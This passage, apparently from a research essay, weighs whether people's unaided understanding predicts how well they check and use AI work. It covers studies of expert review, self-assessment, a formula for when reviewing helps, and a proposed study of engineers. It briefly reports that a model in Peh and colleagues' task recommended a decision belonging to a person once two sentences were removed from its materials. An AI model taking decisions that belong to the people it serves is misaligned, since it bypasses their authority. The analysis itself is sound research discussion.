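*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the planted errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something. This difference fits the "competence shadow" that Siddique expects in hazard analysis. The experts also revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). The test included no novices, so we can't tell how much the experts' expertise helped.

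*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them could have involved modern chatbots. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse.

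That supports unaided tests for work in which people still outperform models. But it compares experiments rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that the most knowledgeable person in a group gets the most from AI. As models improve, there will probably also be more kinds of work in which people make the results worse. This isn't inevitable, since people working with GPT-4o in Riedl and Weidmann's data did better than GPT-4o alone, even though the model beat the average person.

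Together, these studies suggest that knowledge often helps people work with AI and sometimes helps them resist its mistakes. But someone can have the knowledge and still defer to the model, which a test without AI can't show.

### Whether people know how well they are doing

People might compensate for gaps in their knowledge if they knew when to be careful, but the evidence on this is discouraging. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment called *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, in which 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 law school admission questions. They got about three more right than an earlier sample of people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately.

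If a model got every question right, this overconfidence would disappear, because nobody can overestimate a perfect score. But people might be no better at judging the answers, and the problem could return on harder questions.

People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants used AI more often than people predicted they would, and the gap was largest on easy tasks. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort on those tasks. A faster model could change that, but it probably wouldn't change people's habit of using AI.

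People can keep misjudging their own performance after they stop using AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later unaided exam and didn't recognise it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own work when they routinely hand tasks to AI. A scoping review surveys published research and usually doesn't settle whether AI caused the declines. Still, evaluators shouldn't rely on people's own accounts of how well they understand or check AI's work.

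### Counting errors caught and errors added

An evaluator can directly measure how well people check an AI's draft by counting both the errors they correct and the true statements they wrongly change, as Peh and colleagues do. The second count matters because a reviewer can make a draft worse.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review a hazard analysis with 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong. Ana corrects 9 of the wrong statements but introduces errors into 18 of the true ones. Ben corrects only 7 but introduces errors into only 2. Ana's version ends up with 19 errors and Ben's with 5. An evaluator who counted only the errors each reviewer corrected would prefer Ana's review, even though she nearly doubled the total number of errors.

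Now suppose a better model writes the draft and only 2 of the 100 statements are wrong. If Ana and Ben check it as before, Ana's version will contain about 20 errors on average and Ben's about 3.

| | Before review | After Ana's review | After Ben's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the older model's draft | 10 | 19 | 5 |
| Errors in the better model's draft | 2 | About 20 | About 3 |

Ben is now making the document slightly worse too, although his checking hasn't changed. If *e* is the share of statements that are wrong, *H* the share of errors a reviewer corrects and *F* the share of true statements the reviewer spoils, reviewing reduces the number of errors only when:

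e > F ÷ (H + F)

For Ben, this means that at least 3.1% of the statements have to be wrong, and for Ana, at least 18%. The experts in EduPanel's test would need an error rate of about 19% if they acted on every objection and were otherwise like Ana and Ben.

The formula gives equal weight to missing an error and spoiling a true statement. If missing an error is ten times as bad, Ben's review is worthwhile when more than 0.3% of the statements are wrong, and Ana's when more than 2.2% are. Peh and colleagues give a general rule that accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is. It implies that as errors become rarer, a reviewer should require stronger evidence before changing anything.

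A short checking test gives only a rough estimate of checking skill. Someone who catches all five errors in a test might miss others, yet their score on *d′*, the measure Peh and colleagues use, would be infinite. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend adding half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. They also recommend combining results from several tasks.

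### Whether human checking will still add anything

Ben's results illustrate the main argument against relying on human checkers. As models make fewer mistakes, people have fewer to correct and more true statements that they could wrongly change. Peh and colleagues found that models are also good at correcting faulty drafts. A company might therefore do better to pay for a second AI review than to train engineers as reviewers.

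This argument seems right for work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and unaided knowledge will probably become a worse guide to the quality of the result there. It is weaker where a single mistake could burst a reactor, because catching one serious error can make up for a reviewer's many unnecessary corrections.

People may also catch errors that models miss. Suppose a set of draft hazard analyses contains 1,000 errors and an AI reviewer finds 900. A second AI with much the same blind spots might find 10 of the remaining 100. A person who catches 44% of all errors, and the same share of those the first AI missed, would find 44. So the person can add more than the second AI, even though the AI is far better overall. But if the errors that models miss are also unusually hard for people, the person might find only 5. Whether human review is worth paying for depends on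 how much the errors people miss overlap with those models miss, which an organisation can measure by having people and models check the same documents separately.

People also don't have to check a model's work alone. An engineer who suspects that a relief valve is too small can ask another model to recalculate it, then work out why the two answers differ. The engineer needs to understand enough to have a sensible suspicion and recognise a good explanation, but doesn't need to be more accurate than the model at everything. Knowledge may even help more by stopping people from changing correct answers than by helping them find errors. A study that counted only the errors caught could easily miss this benefit.

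A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for six months may also stop checking carefully, so better models could make people worse at catching the errors that remain. This is another reason for companies to plant occasional errors.

### Reasons that do not depend on prediction

Even if unaided tests didn't predict the quality of assisted work, there could be other reasons to want people to understand that work, such as accountability. Peh and colleagues note that employers, courts and publishers hold people responsible for the work they send, however they produced it, so people need to be able to defend it.

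But people are often accountable for work they couldn't do themselves, as nuclear operators are for their contractors' analyses. If they can't understand the work at all, though, making them responsible mostly ensures that there is someone to blame. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to question people about their work than to make them produce it without help.

People also need to recognise which decisions are theirs to make. In one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the model mostly passed a decision back to the person entitled to make it. After the designers removed two sentences from the materials, it recommended a course of action in 7 or 8 of 10 runs. Someone who forwarded that recommendation could be making a colleague's decision, even if the recommendation was good.

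Unaided understanding also matters because AI might not be available. A service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year. An outage hardly matters to someone writing a market report, who can wait or use another model, but it matters much more to a reactor operator, particularly if the same power cut disables both the cooling and the AI. Even when the AI is working, an operator may have too little time to consult it. People in such jobs need to be tested without AI on the actions they would have to take, often enough to show that they can still do them. This isn't a reason to test every graduate on everything without AI.

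A broader reason to value unaided understanding is that it lets people judge for themselves. If people can assess one model's work only by asking another, they may not notice a mistake that both make. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good result, such as how much risk is acceptable for people living near a plant. A model can set out the options and their consequences, but the residents may reasonably want the decision made by people who understand those options and are accountable for the choice.

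Each field needs enough people in the right positions who can exercise this kind of judgement unaided, though not everyone has to be able to. There also has to be some way to identify those who can, which is the best general argument for keeping some unaided tests. This argument gives little guidance on how many people should take the tests, and it can't justify using them to reject someone whose job will never involve that kind of judgement.

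### A study that could settle the prediction

To find out whether unaided understanding predicts good assisted work, researchers need to measure both in the same people and then follow them into their jobs. Riedl and Weidmann measured both with multiple-choice questions but didn't follow the participants into their jobs.

Several chemical companies could recruit 600 new engineers for such a study. Each engineer would take one supervised test without AI, another with AI, and a third on checking AI drafts. Each test should include many tasks, since Peh and colleagues note that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. Ideally, the companies would hire people with a wide range of scores, because a study of only the best candidates would understate how well the tests predict.

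Managers wouldn't see the scores, so they couldn't give the best work to the people who had done well. Over the next two years, experienced engineers who also didn't know the scores would judge samples of each person's work. The researchers could then ask how much the unaided test adds to what the assisted test already predicts. If the tests' correlations with job performance are *a* for the assisted test and *u* for the unaided one, and *r* is the correlation between the tests, the share of the differences in job performance that both tests explain together is:

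R² = (a² + u² − 2 × a × u × r) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.3. The assisted test alone explains 25% of the differences in job performance. If *r* is 0.34, as in Riedl and Weidmann's full sample, adding the unaided test raises this to 27%. If *r* is 0.64, it stays at 25%. So an unaided test can predict job performance and still be unnecessary if the employer has a good assisted test. It might still be useful because its results may stay valid longer when the company changes its AI model.

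To test that, the study would use a fixed version of the model for the first year and a newer one for the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends fixing model versions and watching for people in the comparison group who use AI without permission. If the assisted scores stopped predicting good work after the model changed but the unaided scores didn't, employers would have a practical reason to keep the unaided test.

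Serious AI errors matter most but may be rare, so average job performance could still hide differences in how well engineers catch them. If each engineer did 200 AI-assisted tasks a year and the model made a serious error in one task out of 500, the 600 engineers would encounter about 480 such errors in two years. If those in the top half on the unaided test caught 60% and the others 45%, the researchers would need about 340 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need nearly 580 at the stricter 0.5% level that the guidelines set for new causal claims.

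The greater difficulty is that nobody would know about many of the errors the engineers missed, so the researchers would have to plant some. Planting five per engineer would give them 3,000 chances to see which engineers catch which errors. They should also count the true statements that engineers wrongly change, or the study would favour people like Ana.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that understanding helped, because people who do well in exams may be more careful. To test this, the researchers could randomly choose half of the engineers for extra training without AI and give the others the same amount of training in working with it. If the first group then caught more errors in assisted work, that would be good evidence that unaided understanding helps. If it caught no more, and the unaided scores added nothing to the predictions in either year, supporters of unaided tests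 in that job would have to rely on arguments about accountability, emergencies and the need for independent judgement.
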